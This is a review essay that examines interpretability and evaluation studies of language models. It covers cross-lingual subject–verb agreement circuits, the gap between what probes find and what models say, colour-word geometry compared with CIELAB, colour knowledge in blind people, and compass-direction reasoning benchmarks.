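A grammatical feature that works across languages would depend less on particular words. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, traced how Google's Gemma 2B makes verbs agree with their subjects in English and Spanish. In both languages, one attention head (a component that copies information between words) adds a signal for the subject's number to the vector from which the model predicts the verb. This signal is a direction in the vector, and a small set of neurons in the last layers responds to it. Changing Spanish vectors along the direction found in English switched the predicted verb between singular and plural. This is stronger evidence than a probe score that the model uses the feature, because it shows where the signal comes from and how it affects the prediction.

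Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) tested transfer more widely in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, using distributed alignment search on four models and 15 languages. For subject–verb agreement, pronoun gender ("James lied because he") and filler–gap sentences, they learned a direction in one language and swapped activations along it in the others. Not every language appears in every test, since Chinese, for example, has no number agreement.

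In all three tests, directions transferred to other languages significantly better than to control sentences. In one control, the researchers paired the subject with unrelated continuations, such as "dog" after "the man beside the car" and "run" after "the men beside the car". Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammars at all nine word positions tested.

The sentences in different languages were close translations of each other, so a direction might capture matching words, such as "men" and Italian "uomini", instead of grammatical number. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. First, the directions also worked with new continuations. Second, transfer depended on grammatical similarity, which matching words alone shouldn't cause. Their own figures weaken the second reason, because languages with similar grammars also share more word pieces and more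 words of common origin. Transfer between languages with different scripts is better evidence, and it also exceeded the controls.

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for features shared across languages. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate each vector as the sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. They trained one on Llama 3 8B, whose training text was over 90% English, and another on Aya 23 8B, which was built for 23 languages. In each language, they found the 32 features that most affected probes for number, gender, tense and other properties. Up to half of these features were the same across languages, and one was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender.

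Removing every feature shared by at least two languages lowered the probes' average accuracy on Llama 3 to 61%, and removing only the most widely shared quarter lowered it to 64%. The probes therefore depend on shared features, but the experiment doesn't show that Llama does, because it measured only the probes' answers.

To test the model itself, Brinkmann and colleagues had it translate sentences between English, French, German and Turkish while they raised or lowered the value of a single feature. This often changed the translation as intended, for example from present to past tense, and rarely changed other grammatical properties. For some properties, though, changing one feature wasn't enough. The values also had to be well outside the model's normal range, which sometimes produced nonsense or endless repetition, and the researchers tuned them separately for different languages and properties.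 Because the values were so extreme, the experiment shows that a feature can control the output, but not that it normally does.

Brinkmann and colleagues also noticed that some features with a large effect on a probe had little effect on the model's translations.

### Syntax that a model encodes but doesn't express

Many of these experiments can only explain correct answers. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) traces subject–verb agreement in 29 languages but excludes examples where the model doesn't produce the right verb form. Brinkmann and colleagues filtered their test sentences similarly. A model might also give a wrong answer even when its vectors contain the right one.

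Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, looked for such cases in sentences like "John told Mary to leave" and "John promised Mary to leave". Mary is to leave in the first sentence, and John is to leave in the second. A model that always picks the noun nearest to "leave" would get the first sentence right and the second wrong.

Lu and colleagues wrote 48 such sentences, split equally between English, Chinese and German, and tested seven models. They compared the models' answers to questions such as "Who is understood to leave early?" with the answers of linear probes. They also applied each model's output layer to vectors from earlier layers, to see which name it would have favoured at that point. Averaged over all the sentences, the best probe in every model was at least as accurate as the best earlier layer, which was at least as accurate as the model's final answers.

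The gap was largest in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3 0.6B, which correctly answered 25.0% of the questions about "promised"-type sentences, while a probe got 90.3% of these sentences right. The table compares this model with Qwen3 14B on the 24 sentences of this type.

| Test on "promised"-type sentences | Qwen3 0.6B (%) | Qwen3 14B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a question | 25.0 | 79.2 |
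| Choosing a paraphrase | 50.0 | 58.3 |
| Choosing between names, both orders averaged | 50.0 | 93.8 |
| Choosing between labels, both orders averaged | 64.6 | 95.8 |
| Best probe | 90.3 | 100 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the gap persists in the larger model, mainly because the model scored 58.3% on paraphrases while the probe scored 100%. But balancing the order of the options raises the model's accuracy to about 95%, which closes most of the gap. A different scoring method, without balancing, gave 50.0%. The result for the larger model therefore depends heavily on how the researchers ask the question.

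The smaller model's probe could learn that "promised" goes with the first name without finding any syntax, so Lu and colleagues retrained the probes with each verb left out in turn. In all six smaller models, the best probe's accuracy on "promised"-type sentences fell by at least 30 points. In the 14B model, one probe fell only from 100% to 88.9%, and another from 95.8% to 94.4%. The study therefore lacks a clear case in which a probe finds general syntax that the model consistently fails to express. In the smaller models, where there is a gap, the probes mostly recognise verbs. The probes do find a general relation in the 14B model, but its gap mostly disappears under balanced testing.

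The errors also don't always fit a preference for the nearest noun. On the same questions, the version of Qwen3 0.6B without instruction tuning did better on "promised"-type sentences (70.8%) than on "told"-type ones (37.5%), the reverse of what that preference would produce.

The study's interventions are more informative about probes. Lu and colleagues pushed the smaller instruction-tuned model's vectors along the probe's direction, at up to 2.5 times the strengths they had first planned, but this corrected none of its 18 wrong answers to questions about "promised"-type sentences. Replacing whole vectors with those from another sentence did correct some answers. The correction rate was up to 37 percentage points higher when the model had answered correctly about the other sentence than when it had answered wrongly.

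In the two models without instruction tuning, this replacement worked best at or near the layer where the probe did best. In the two instruction-tuned models, it worked best about ten layers later. The probe may therefore have found information at a layer where the model can't yet use it to produce its output, or in a direction the model never uses for that.

The 37 points should be treated with caution, because a whole vector carries much more information than who leaves, and Lu and colleagues chose the best layer after trying many. At some other layers, correct donors did worse than wrong ones, by as much as 42 points on "told"-type sentences in the 14B model. Because the differences are this large in both directions and come from so few sentences, the effects may not appear at the same layers in a larger test.

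### Publication bias

Most studies report positive results like these. Graichen and colleagues reviewed papers up to July 2025. Of the 140 studies of models' internal mechanisms, 79% reported clear evidence of syntactic knowledge, as did 85% of the probing studies. The two groups overlap because some studies of mechanisms also use probes.

Publication bias probably inflates these success rates. Negative probing results are hard to publish because reviewers can blame the probe, the layer or the amount of training data instead of the model. The review can't estimate how many negative results remain unpublished, because statistical tests for publication bias need comparable effect sizes, and it recorded only whether each study reported success, mixed results or failure.

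Unpublished failures may matter less for probing than the 85% suggests, though. Almost any network's vectors contain information about the sentence's syntax, and researchers usually probe for properties they expect to find. So a high success rate would be unsurprising even if every study were published, and it would not show whether models use the syntax.

Graichen and colleagues also found that probing succeeded at similar rates across different areas of grammar, although the models' own accuracy varied a lot. On BLiMP, median accuracy was above 85% for every kind of agreement but below 75% for quantifiers and several other areas where grammar interacts with meaning. They take this as further evidence that probing success is a poor guide to how well models use syntax. The comparison is rough, because a three-way classification in which most studies count as successes can hide large differences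 in probe accuracy.

For interventions, selective reporting could be a bigger problem than missing papers. A researcher can try dozens of layers, several positions in the sentence and many intervention strengths, then report the combination with the largest effect. Random directions and unrelated sentences are useful controls only if the researcher searches just as hard for the best result on them. Choosing the layer and strength on one set of sentences and reporting the result on another would remove much of the advantage gained by searching, and would make a failed intervention easier to interpret.

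## Colour words compared with the space of perceived colour

A sentence usually contains enough information to work out its parse tree, but a text-only model can learn about colours only from how people use colour words. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compared models' vectors for colour terms with the CIELAB colour space. Later work on colour words followed its approach, while experiments that prompt models with RGB codes are a separate line of research.

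### CIELAB and the naming data

The three dimensions of the CIELAB colour space are a colour's lightness, its position between green and red, and its position between blue and yellow. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) reports that the smallest distance people can notice in this space, under controlled conditions, is about 2.3.

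Abdou and colleagues connected this space to words through an existing survey in which 51 American English speakers named 330 colour chips, using a single word for each chip. The speakers used 122 terms, and the researchers kept the 18 that came up at least 100 times. These were the 11 basic terms (such as red, blue and brown) plus maroon, peach, olive, turquoise, violet, lavender and aqua. A term's position in CIELAB is the average position of the chips that people gave that name.

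The researchers took the terms' vectors from BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. In one version of the experiment, they gave the models each term by itself. In another, called controlled contexts, they put every term into the same 366 sentences, such as "the skirt is red" and "i have a red skirt", and averaged each term's vectors. Differences between the averaged vectors therefore can't come from differences between the sentences.

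### Comparing two tables of similarities

Representational similarity analysis compares two spaces without training a map between them. The researcher makes a table for each space showing how similar every pair of items is, then correlates the two tables. With 18 colour terms, each table has 153 pairs.

In the models, the similarity of two terms was the correlation between their vectors. In CIELAB, it was

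similarity = exp(−0.001 d²)

where d is the distance between the two colours. At d = 10 the similarity is exp(−0.1), or about 0.90. At d = 50 it is exp(−2.5), or about 0.08. By d = 100 it is practically zero. The formula comes from psychology, and it reflects the assumption that beyond a certain distance two colours simply look different, so moving them further apart changes nothing.

This assumption does not affect the result. Abdou and colleagues compared the tables using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the similarities. The formula always gives a lower similarity for a larger distance, so using the plain distances would have produced the same τ with the opposite sign.

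For BERT in controlled contexts, τ was 0.24 at the best layer. This is the share of comparisons (for example, whether violet or olive is more similar to purple) on which CIELAB and the model agree, minus the share on which they disagree. A τ of 0.24 therefore means that they agree on about 62% of comparisons and disagree on about 38%, whereas unrelated tables would agree on half. The match is loose but real, since shuffling the colours among the terms removed it. It came mostly from broad groups. For example, violet was close to purple and lavender in both spaces and far from olive and black, but the order within such groups didn't match consistently.

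The table shows these results beside two baselines. The first is a set of co-occurrence vectors, which record how strongly each colour term is associated with every other word in the vocabulary, based on the words that appear near it in web text. The second is fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. Numbers in brackets are averages over all layers.

| Vectors | Similarity analysis (τ) | Linear map (selectivity) |
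|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence within 1 word | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| Co-occurrence within 2 words | 0.11 | 0.70 |
| Co-occurrence within 3 words | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| fastText | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| BERT, term by itself | 0.16 (0.01) | 0.75 (0.73) |
| BERT, controlled contexts | 0.24 (0.19) | 0.76 (0.75) |
| ELECTRA, term by itself | 0.13 (0.01) | 0.75 (0.64) |
| ELECTRA, controlled contexts | 0.23 (0.16) | 0.78 (0.76) |

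BERT encodes the structure of colour space markedly better than co-occurrence counts do, but its lead over fastText in the similarity analysis is only 0.01. Abdou and colleagues' conclusion that BERT does markedly better than simple word statistics therefore holds only for the counts. Even the small lead over fastText comes from picking BERT's best layer, and its average layer did worse than fastText. Scores rose with model size, from 0.08 in the smallest BERT to 0.24 in the largest, so size seems to have brought BERT up to fastText's level rather than beyond it. The analysis is decent evidence that some of the structure of colour can be learned from text, but not good evidence that this takes more than learning which words appear near each other.

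### Mapping words to colours

The linear map seems to give much stronger results. Abdou and colleagues trained a linear regression to predict a chip's three CIELAB coordinates from a vector for that chip, and tested it on chips left out of training. They made the chip's vector by averaging the vectors of the terms that people had used for it. If 40 speakers called a chip "blue" and 11 called it "turquoise", its vector would be

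(40 × blue + 11 × turquoise) / 51

The control task randomly swapped coordinates among the chips. Selectivity here is the share of the variation in the coordinates that the map explains, minus the share it explains in the control task.

There are 330 chips but only 18 term vectors behind them, and this makes the scores hard to interpret. Because the map is linear, its prediction for the chip above is

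(40 × prediction for blue + 11 × prediction for turquoise) / 51

The map only has to assign a point in CIELAB to each of the 18 terms, because the naming data determines which chips go with each term. BERT's vectors have 1,024 dimensions, so a linear map can send 18 of them to any 18 points, unless one vector is a linear combination of the others. The same is true of random vectors. A map trained on them could learn that "blue" goes with blue chips, and then do well on the left-out blue chips because people had given them the same name.

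The control task doesn't detect this, because swapping the coordinates breaks the link between a chip's names and its colour. The control score would therefore be low even for random vectors, and selectivity would be high.

The results for terms without context suggest that this worry applies in practice. Averaged over BERT's layers, these vectors had a τ of 0.01, so their similarities were almost unrelated to colour. Yet the linear map's average selectivity was 0.73, close to the 0.76 with controlled contexts. Most of that 0.76 therefore probably reflects how consistently people name colour chips.

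The vectors' arrangement can still make some difference, because the regression penalises large weights and some arrangements need larger weights than others. This might explain why BERT and ELECTRA scored 0.04 to 0.06 higher than fastText. Leaving out whole terms would be a better test of the model. For example, researchers could remove every chip that anyone called "purple", train the map on the rest, and check whether it places the vector for "purple" between red and blue. This would be a difficult test, with only 17 terms left to train on.

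### Warm and cool colours

Warm colours such as red, orange and yellow matched CIELAB better on average than cool colours such as blue and green. Abdou and colleagues link this to a 2017 study by Gibson and others, who found that people across languages communicate warm colours more efficiently, with listeners needing fewer guesses to find the right colour chip. Gibson's group argues that this is because the things people care about are more often warm-coloured, while backgrounds such as sky and grass are cool. Abdou and colleagues suggest that this bias affects how people write about colours, and that models learn it from that text.

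The linear map's results have a simpler explanation. If everyone calls two chips "green", both have the same vector, so the map has to predict the same point for both. Its predictions should therefore be worse for terms that cover a large area of colour space. Igali and Shamoi (2026) point out in *Beyond Color Geometry* that green covers a much larger area than yellow, and the map's predictions were indeed relatively poor for groups of chips that people mostly called "green" or "blue". This can't explain the difference in the similarity analysis, which uses one point per term, but that difference is based on very few colours.

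Abdou and colleagues also examined how the use of a colour term related to its match with CIELAB. Terms that often appear in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", matched less well, and terms that describe a wide variety of things matched better. Direct statements such as "The banana is yellow" made no significant difference. These results cover only 18 terms, but they hint that the colour structure comes from many ordinary descriptions rather than from explicit facts.

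### Descriptions that people invent

Most people describe colours with more than one word, and some invent unusual names. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idobro (2023), in *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs*, collected 953,522 colours with English names from a website where anyone can name a colour. They scored each name for how concrete and how subjective it was. "Red pine brown" is fairly concrete, at 4.3 on a scale from 1 to 5, while "mysterious skyscape" scores 1.9. "Mathematically perfect purple" has the highest possible score for subjectivity.

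They then trained linear maps from these names to colours, using BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and fastText. The match was low overall and got worse as the names became more subjective. FastText was again a strong baseline. With BERT, the regression scored 0.401 on names that contained a colour word and 0.381 on names that didn't.

These scores are much lower than 0.76, but I would not read the difference as a measure of how much harder creative names are. -- 

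The new data also removed the shortcut.

With almost a million names, a linear map cannot fit each one separately and has to use patterns that many names share. This makes 0.4 better evidence than the higher 0.76. The gap between names with and without a colour word is also small. A map can learn from examples where "green" belongs, but a name like "wet earth" has no colour word, so its vector must contain some information about the colour of the thing named.

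In a second experiment, Loyola and colleagues asked the models to compare two colour names directly, without using any map. "Rotten meat red", for example, should be darker than "ripe red pepper". The prompt gave several completed comparisons and then one with the comparative word hidden, and the model ranked 81 possible answers. The score was the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer, so a model that always ranked it second would score 0.5. The models did surprisingly well, and subjective names were no harder than others.

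The researchers suggest that the models keep some colour structure that doesn't translate into colour space. Another possibility is that a few comparatives, such as "darker" and "lighter", are correct so often that a model can score well by always ranking them first. This would also explain why subjectivity made no difference. The researchers don't report the score for that strategy. Swapping the two names would be a simple way to test this explanation, because the answer should change from "darker" to "lighter".

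### Alignment across languages and layers

The 2026 study by Loyola and colleagues tested newer models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, on colour descriptions in several languages. One dataset has 8,521 descriptions in ten languages, mostly plain ones such as "dark green". Another has 21,364 descriptions in six languages, which are more creative. The researchers averaged the vectors of all the word pieces in each description, then compared the similarities between these averages with the similarities between the colours in CIELAB, again without training a map. Their measure, centred kernel alignment, is 1 when two tables of similarities match perfectly and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

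Alignment with CIELAB was weak, between 0 and 0.2, and fell by about 80% between its peak and the final layer on the two datasets of descriptions. The researchers place the peak in early to intermediate layers, but on samples of the plain English descriptions, Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5 7B all peaked at layer 0, before the model has done any processing. The best match with colour space in these models therefore comes from averaging fixed word vectors, which fits fastText's strong results in the earlier studies.

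English descriptions that contained a basic colour term had peak alignments of 0.31 to 0.41, three to four times higher than those for descriptions without one, such as "dull teal".

The researchers also checked whether a model arranges the same colours similarly when people describe them in different languages, such as Korean and Polish. Agreement between languages ranged from 0.15 to 0.7. It was highest at layer 0 in most models and usually lower by the last layer. The researchers conclude that models learn a partly universal geometry of colour language, but not a geometry of colour perception.

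The difference between 0.2 and 0.7 may exaggerate this contrast. The measure tends to give higher values for smaller samples, and the sets of colours that two languages share are probably much smaller than the full English dataset. When the researchers cut the English data to 122 descriptions, Qwen's alignment with CIELAB at the final layer was 0.08, compared with 0.02 on a sample of up to 1,000. Random vectors scored close to zero against CIELAB, but the researchers didn't report the same check for pairs of languages. Related languages also share word pieces, which would raise agreement at layer 0 without any shared understanding of colour.

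Despite the weak alignment, a linear probe on Mistral's vectors classified colour descriptions as warm or cool with 96.7% accuracy, where guessing would score about 50%. This task is much easier than placing a colour in three dimensions. A probe could do well by learning whether "red", "pink", "blue" and "green" are warm or cool, and the study doesn't test it on colour words left out of training.

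Loyola and colleagues argue that alignment predicts how well probes do at each layer, and report a correlation of 0.70 for one model and task. But this was one of 120 correlations, of which 12.5% were significant, compared with the 5% expected by chance. In Mistral, the probe was most accurate at layer 6, but alignment on the English samples peaked at layer 0.

### The hue circle in models that see

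One might expect models trained on images to match colour space better. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) examined three models that take both images and text: Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They showed the models shapes in 100 hues, evenly spaced around the HSV colour wheel used in graphics software. For each hue, they averaged the vectors that each model's vision part passes to its language part, then subtracted the average over all hues.

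The hues formed a closed loop, as expected, but the greens were bunched together. Savietto and colleagues interpret the bunching as a sign that language has distorted the circle by pulling together the hues that people call "green". The three models' similarity tables were almost the same, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.98.

The choice of colour wheel could also explain why the greens bunch together. Equal steps around the HSV wheel don't look equal to people. On a standard screen, moving 30° from pure green towards yellow covers a CIELAB distance of about 18, while 30° from orange to yellow covers about 74. A model that matched human perception would therefore bunch the greens too. Comparing the loop with CIELAB would show how much of the warping is left to attribute to language.

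The study's interventions are more conclusive. To make a model see blue instead of red, the researchers changed each vector h that came from the image to

h′ = h − (h · r) r + (h · r) b

where r and b are the directions for red and blue, each of length 1. They therefore added as much blue as they had removed red.

This worked on ordinary photographs, even though the directions came from simple drawings. Over 300 attempts each, the models reported the new colour 85% to 96% of the time. Qwen, for example, described a red rose as blue.

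Those directions were averages of the vectors for each colour. When Savietto and colleagues used directions from trained probes instead, the intervention worked only 3.7% of the time in Qwen and Gemma, and 61.1% in InternVL. So a probe can find a direction that separates colours in its training data even though the model hardly uses it. None of the studies of text-only models above altered the vectors, so they don't show whether those models use the colour structure in their vectors.

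In another test, the models chose which of several coloured squares was most similar to a target colour. Similarity between the models' own vectors predicted their confidence better than distance around the HSV wheel did, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.84 compared with 0.60 to 0.66. The two measures predicted which square the model would choose about equally well.

### Why the scores differ so much

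The studies of text-only models seem to disagree partly because they report such different kinds of scores.

| Study and test | What it compares with colour | Trained map or probe? | Score | Score if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdou and colleagues, similarity analysis | 18 common terms | No | τ of 0.24 | 0 |
| Abdou and colleagues, linear map | 330 chips named with 18 terms | Yes | 0.76 | About 0 for shuffled coordinates |
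| Loyola and colleagues (2023), linear map | Names from a website | Yes | About 0.4 | 0 |
| Loyola and colleagues (2026), kernel alignment | Descriptions of one or more words | No | 0 to 0.2 | About 0 |
| Loyola and colleagues (2026), probe | Warm or cool | Yes | 96.7% | About 50% |

Scores are low in tests without a trained map and higher in tests with one. A map or probe can pick out the few directions that relate to colour and ignore everything else. Similarity analysis counts all the differences between two vectors, including how formal, common or poetic the words are, so a low score can mean that colour is a small part of what the vectors contain, not that it is missing. The other main difference is in the words tested. Every study that compared plain colour terms with unusual descriptions found that the plain terms matched perceived colour better.

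Some models trained on images also show a weaker match in later layers, so a lack of visual experience may not explain the decline in language models. Igali and Shamoi compared 11 image models with a description of human colour categories based on a survey of 2,496 people, in which a colour can belong partly to several categories, such as red and dark red. Models trained to match images with captions started with a good match, which declined steadily through the layers. Only the two models trained to fill in missing parts of images kept a good match to the last layer. These two also matched the human categories best after the researchers controlled for CIELAB distance. The models differ in other ways, but the pattern suggests that later layers keep information that is useful for their training task, and neither matching captions nor predicting the next word requires much detail about shades.

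Human similarity judgments are another possible standard besides CIELAB. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023) compared the colour similarity judgments of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with those of people. It found a strong match, and the models' judgments didn't simply reproduce RGB or CIELAB distances. The paper compared the models' answers rather than their vectors, and a model could give human-like judgments even if its raw vectors matched CIELAB poorly.

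### Colour knowledge in people born blind

People who have never seen also learn about colours from language. Marmor (1978), in *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics*, asked 48 students to rank all 36 pairs of nine colour names by similarity. Sixteen had been blind from birth or early infancy, 16 had lost their sight later, and 16 were sighted. Marmor then used a statistical method to place the names on a plane, with names ranked as more similar closer together.

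All three groups produced a colour circle in roughly the order of the rainbow. The early-blind group swapped only two pairs of neighbours, gold with yellow and purple with violet. But their circle accounted for only 44% of the variation in their rankings, compared with 79% for the sighted group, and individuals differed much more. Some students knew about the spectrum from science classes, but those who said they had thought of it didn't produce better circles. The students mostly described learning about colours from conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, and from advice on how to dress.

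An earlier experiment by Shepard and Cooper with six blind adults had found only two groups, of warm and cool colours. *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted* (1992) reports that the rankings of totally blind people all fell outside the range of those with normal colour vision. Colour-blind participants had learned relations between colour words that they couldn't see in the colours. Their rankings of the names produced the full colour circle, but the circle collapsed between red and green when they ranked the colours themselves.

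Marmor drew a similar distinction. People born blind can learn how colour words relate to each other, but not how to pick out the things the words apply to. Tests of text-only models measure the first kind of knowledge. They show at most that a model has learned something loosely like the blind students' colour circle.

Blind people's knowledge of the colours of particular things is less consistent. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes a study by Judy Kim and colleagues of 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people. Kim reports, in a summary quoted in *theories of color among blind people* (2021), that the blind participants often disagreed about the usual colour of things like strawberries. Yet they made the same predictions as sighted people about unfamiliar objects, based on whether an object was natural or made by people and whether its colour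 mattered for its function. Kim argues that people learn this kind of explanation more easily than arbitrary pairings of objects and colours.

Word-vector studies usually assume a different way of learning. *How do blind people know that blue is cold?* found associations such as "red is hot" and "blue is cold" in word vectors. *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025) notes that many people born blind have these associations too. Patterns of word use could explain them, but are less likely to explain a prediction about an object that nobody has written about.

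*Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an experiment in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour to sort them into groups.

### What language supplies beyond colour

Colour may be one of the easier parts of sensory experience to learn about from text. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with those of four models from 2023 (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini). Of the 18 rating scales, seven covered properties such as pleasantness and concreteness, six covered the senses, and five covered actions with parts of the body. For example, people rated how much they experience "flower" by smelling. The researchers asked the models how much human beings do,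 because otherwise the models answered that they had no body.

For each scale, the researchers tested whether a model agreed with individual people as much as people agreed with each other. GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which were trained only on text, together passed in 6 of 14 cases on the non-sensory scales, but in none of the 12 on the sensory scales or the 10 on the action scales. GPT-4, whose training included images, passed on all seven non-sensory scales, four of the six sensory scales and two of the five action scales.

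Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely related to vision, and suggest that training on images was a major reason. The pattern is consistent with this, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, which was trained on text, performed about as well as GPT-4, so a better text-only model may be able to achieve much of the same improvement without images.

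The study compares ratings rather than vectors, and it has no scale for colour. Its vision ratings measure how strongly people experience something by seeing it, not which colours look alike. A model could misjudge how much people experience a flower by smell and still place violet next to purple. Xu and colleagues say that people can learn about colour through language but may have to experience movement, which people describe less often.

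## Direction words and spatial relations

Directions have a simple geometry that is easy to write out as text, but text-only models might well struggle with words like "left", which people learn partly by turning and reaching. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) used this geometry to test whether models could connect direction words to positions in a small grid. They also tested whether models could connect colour words to colour codes. They prompted the models and scored the answers, so the study measured behaviour rather than the vectors inside the models.

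### Grids and colour codes

A grid world is a block of up to eight rows and eight columns, filled with zeros except for a single 1. The position of the 1 determines the answer, so a 1 in the middle of the top row is "north". A prompt contains about 20 solved grids and one unsolved grid, for which the model has to supply the right word. The model's weights don't change, so it must learn the task from the prompt. Patel and Pavlick used six spatial terms (left, right, up, down, top and bottom) and eight compass directions. In the colour task, the world is an RGB code, which gives the amounts of red, green and blue from 0 to 255, so red is (255, 0, 0). The 367 colour names and codes came from Abdou and colleagues.

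The main test used words that weren't in the prompt. If the prompt contained north, east and northeast, for example, the test would cover south, west and southwest. In the colour version, the prompt contained six primary and secondary colours and 57 others from a single region, such as shades of red, and the model had to name colours outside that region.

A model could pass by remembering that maps put north at the top, or by having read tables of colour codes. Patel and Pavlick therefore rotated the worlds as well. Suppose the prompt shows "north" at the right edge and "east" at the bottom:

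```
north       east        ?
0 0 0       0 0 0       0 0 0
0 0 1       0 0 0       1 0 0
0 0 0       0 1 0       0 0 0
```

The third grid must be "south", because south is opposite north. A model that relied on ordinary maps would answer "west", which in this world is at the top.

The researchers rotated the compass and the colour codes by 90°, 180° and 270° and averaged the results. They also swapped spatial terms in pairs, such as left and right. For comparison, they built a world with names assigned to positions at random, so that the relations between the words no longer helped. A model that uses those relations should do equally well in the original and rotated worlds, and badly in the random one.

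GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, showed this pattern. The table shows how often the model's top answer was right in tests on held-out words.

| Held-out words | Original world | Rotated worlds | Random world | Guessing within the category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial terms | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Compass directions | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Colours | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

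Guessing from the model's whole vocabulary would score about 0. Four GPT-2 models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, scored at most 0.14 in the original worlds. The smallest gave a word from the right category 53% of the time, compared with 98% for GPT-3.

Rotation made almost no difference, so GPT-3 probably wasn't recalling maps or colour tables. The random-world result is harder to interpret. In an easier test, the prompt included examples of every word and only the grid was new. GPT-3 scored 0.45 on spatial terms in the original world and 0.44 in the rotated one, but 0.16 in the random one. If each name in the random world had stayed in one part of the grid, GPT-3 could have copied the answer from the examples. Either the names moved around, so no method could have succeeded, or GPT-3 has trouble learning positions that conflict with how the words relate.

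### How good GPT-3's answers were

The lenient scoring accepted any answer that contained part of the right name, such as "red" for "deep tuscan red". The 0.00 for guessing colours is therefore too low a baseline, because a model that always answered "blue" would match every name containing "blue". The 0.11 from the random world is a better baseline.

When Patel and Pavlick required an exact match, GPT-3's scores in the original world fell to 0.09 for spatial terms and 0.10 for compass directions, both below the guessing rate, and to 0.19 for colours. A spatial term such as "left" has no shorter partial answer, so GPT-3 probably often wrote the right word and then added more text. The original and rotated scores stayed within 0.01 of each other under this stricter rule, so the main pattern doesn't depend on the scoring.

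Many of GPT-3's mistakes were also reasonable. The right spatial term was among its top three answers 64% of the time. A single grid hardly distinguishes "up" from "top", which may explain some of the gap between 28% and 64%. For colours, GPT-3's answer was on average 96 away from the right one in RGB space, compared with 175 for a random colour name. The paper's text gives an accuracy of over 40% for colours, but this matches the result for an easier version (0.42), in which the examples came from across the colour space.

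After a prompt that showed only north, south, east and west, GPT-3 scored 0.12 on northeast and the other compound directions, about the same as guessing. It may have been unable to combine the words, or the prompt may have implied that only four answers were allowed.

Predicting the held-out compass words also required less geometry than the rotated worlds suggest. A model can find south just from its being the opposite of north, which it could easily learn from text. A harder prompt would show north at the right edge and northeast in the bottom right corner, then ask for the direction at the bottom edge. The answer, "east", can't be worked out only from which words are opposites.

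### Reasoning with altered axes

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the axes by instruction instead of by example. They used compass directions to describe where objects were, then asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2 for the coordinates. East is normally (1, 0), but in the altered versions they swapped, rotated or randomly permuted the axes. They also asked each model separately to state the new directions, which helped to distinguish a failure to reason from a failure to understand the instructions.

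The study had 11 tasks, including arithmetic in base 9 and chess with the knights and bishops swapped. Under the altered rules, the models beat chance on most tasks, but they did consistently and substantially worse than under the usual rules. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have some general skill but also rely on procedures that work only under familiar conditions.

GPT-3's nearly identical scores in the original and rotated worlds seem to conflict with this, but it got fewer than a third of the held-out words right even in the original world, so its score had little room to fall. Wu and colleagues chose tasks that models already did well under normal conditions, where scores could fall further. Equal scores in two worlds are therefore weaker evidence of abstraction when both scores are low.

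### Lakes, islands and roads

Cohn and Blackwell (2025), in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions, Revisited*, tested 28 models on 5,760 questions about ordinary compass directions. One asks where the lake is if you are walking south along its east shore (west). Another asks where the sea is if you are on the east shore of an island (east). Others involve a park, a road or turning around. Cohn and Blackwell also varied who was travelling and how, from walking to unicycling.

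Guessing would score 0.125. Scores ranged from 0.16 for OLMo 2 to 0.92 for OpenAI's o1 (December 2024). Details that shouldn't matter affected the results. For instance, GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse with "she is" than with "he is", and worse with unicycling than with walking.

The road questions were the hardest, and even o1 got only 55% of them right. GPT-4.5 got all of them wrong and every other question right, and 91% of its wrong answers pointed along the road instead of towards it. Cohn and Blackwell suspect that GPT-4.5's training data included the benchmark, although memorised answers should have helped with the road questions too. They acknowledge that the road questions could be better worded.

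The benchmark requires less spatial reasoning than it seems to, because two rules are enough to answer all 5,760 questions. For a lake, park or road, the answer is the opposite of the side named in the question, and for the sea around an island, it is the same side. Neither the traveller's heading nor turning around ever affects the answer.

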